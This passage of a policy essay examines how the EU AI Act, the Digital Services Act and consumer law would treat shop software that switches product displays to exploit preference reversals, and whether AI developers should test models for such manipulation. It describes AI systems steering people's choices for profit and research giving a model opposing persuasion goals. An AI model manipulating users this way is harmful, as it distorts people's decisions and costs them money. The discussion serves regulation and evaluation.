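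### One shop under the EU AI Act

Suppose an online shop in the European Union sells the two CD changers from Hsee and colleagues' experiment, where people valued the low-distortion machine more when they saw the two side by side, and the 20-disc machine more when they saw each alone. The shop's software shows a comparison table when the shop earns more from the low-distortion machine, and shows one machine at a time when it earns more from the 20-disc machine. Shoppers can find the same specifications for both machines either way.

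The most relevant ban is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. A regulator would have to prove every element in the table.

| Element | How it applies to the shop |
|---|---|
| An AI system | Likely if the software learned from sales data which display to use, but doubtful if a programmer wrote a fixed rule |
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable, because shoppers see the display but not the reason for it, and every fact is true |
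| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Hard to prove, because shoppers can find all the facts, although one display makes them harder to compare |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Provable for a group if the shop assigns displays at random, but hard to prove for one shopper |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Very hard to prove, because the shopper still gets a working CD changer |

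Because of the words "aim or effect", the regulator does not have to prove that anyone at the shop planned to distort behaviour. But the technique must also be "purposefully" manipulative, so the shop could argue that its software simply learned which display sold more.

Proving significant harm is probably the regulator's biggest obstacle. In the experiment, people who saw both machines valued the low-distortion one at $24 more on average. If both cost the same, a shopper who ends up with the other machine loses about $24 by that measure. But she gains $44 by the values people gave when they saw only one machine. The regulator would have to explain why the first measure is the right one and why a $24 loss is significant.

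A regulator could point out that a million losses of $24 add up to $24 million. The EU AI Act covers harm to groups, and its preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's ban on harmful manipulation treat financial loss as a possible harm and consider its scale, duration and reversibility. The shop could reply that the preamble does not treat ordinary, lawful commercial practices as harmful manipulation in themselves, and that customers can return the machine.

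Experiments are unlikely to establish whether a system causes significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, but they used a lower standard of harm in their own studies, partly because causing participants real harm would be unethical. A test before release can therefore show that a system changes people's choices, but the regulator would have to infer significant harm from other evidence, such as records of what customers lost.

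Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. People of all kinds make inconsistent choices, so a preference reversal alone would not count as one of these vulnerabilities. The ban would be more likely to apply if the software showed single-item displays mainly to older customers, or to people in debt who were choosing between loans.

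### The code of practice and the Digital Services Act

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers companies that develop models, not shops. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess their most powerful models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A shopping assistant with millions of users might fit that description, but the code would not cover the shop's own layout software, because it isn't a general-purpose model.

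The Digital Services Act looks more promising. Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, even if no significant harm results. But it covers only platforms that host other people's content or goods, such as marketplaces, and not shops that sell only their own stock. It also excludes practices that EU consumer law already covers, which may include this one.

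Consumer law could therefore be the regulator's best option. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort the average consumer's buying decisions. The regulator would still have to show that switching displays for profit is unfair, even though shops have long put profitable goods at eye level. But it could use a randomised comparison of the two displays as evidence of distortion, without proving that each shopper suffered significant harm.

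If the shop were a marketplace, the Digital Services Act's rules on recommender systems would also apply. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms the main criteria they use to recommend things and any options users have to change those criteria. The Act's definition of a recommender includes software that determines how prominently information appears, so it could cover software that switches between a table and single items. The marketplace might then have to disclose that profit affects the display. A sentence in the terms probably wouldn't help many shoppers, but a regulator could check it.

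Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. That version couldn't choose a display for Ana based on her history, but it could still show everyone whichever display earned more. The platforms must assess systemic risks from their services, including risks to consumer protection. Regulators can also require them to explain how they designed and tested their algorithms. This could be the most useful power, because a company that learned which display to use by experimenting on customers may have records of the displays' effects.

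### Is a specific test worth requiring?

In Google DeepMind's human studies, researchers already gave the model opposite goals, such as promoting a stable or a risky fund, which is part of what a test for exploitation needs. As an easy first step toward a full test, they could search the existing transcripts for differences in how the model asked its questions under each goal. If it asked people to compare the funds directly more often when promoting the stable one, that would justify an experiment with fixed question formats.

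However, a developer can test only its own model, and the shop often decides how to present a choice. The shop in the CD changer example may not use a language model at all. A requirement on developers would therefore miss many of the systems most likely to exploit inconsistent preferences.

Developers disagree about how much attention ordinary persuasion needs. Google DeepMind (2026) justifies its testing by saying that AI is becoming part of everyday life and people need to know that nobody can misuse it to manipulate them. Akbulut and colleagues add that harm too small to matter to one person may still be large for society. That argument applies well to preference reversals, since a platform can profit by slightly shifting choices across millions of purchases. But Google's threshold covers only severe harm, and OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk. Rienecker and colleagues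 want wider audits of commercial recommendations because assistants increasingly determine which companies a customer considers.

Cost is a weak objection to testing by the largest companies. Google recruited several times as many people for its manipulation studies as a three-group test needs to detect a shift of 10 percentage points. A stronger objection is that nobody has shown how much a real system gains by choosing the format, so regulators could impose an expensive test for a small problem. But companies can keep their own experiments private, so outsiders will not learn the size of the problem if they wait for evidence before testing. It would make more sense to start with a few large shopping and gambling platforms, where a change of format can directly affect what people buy, than to require the test for every new model.
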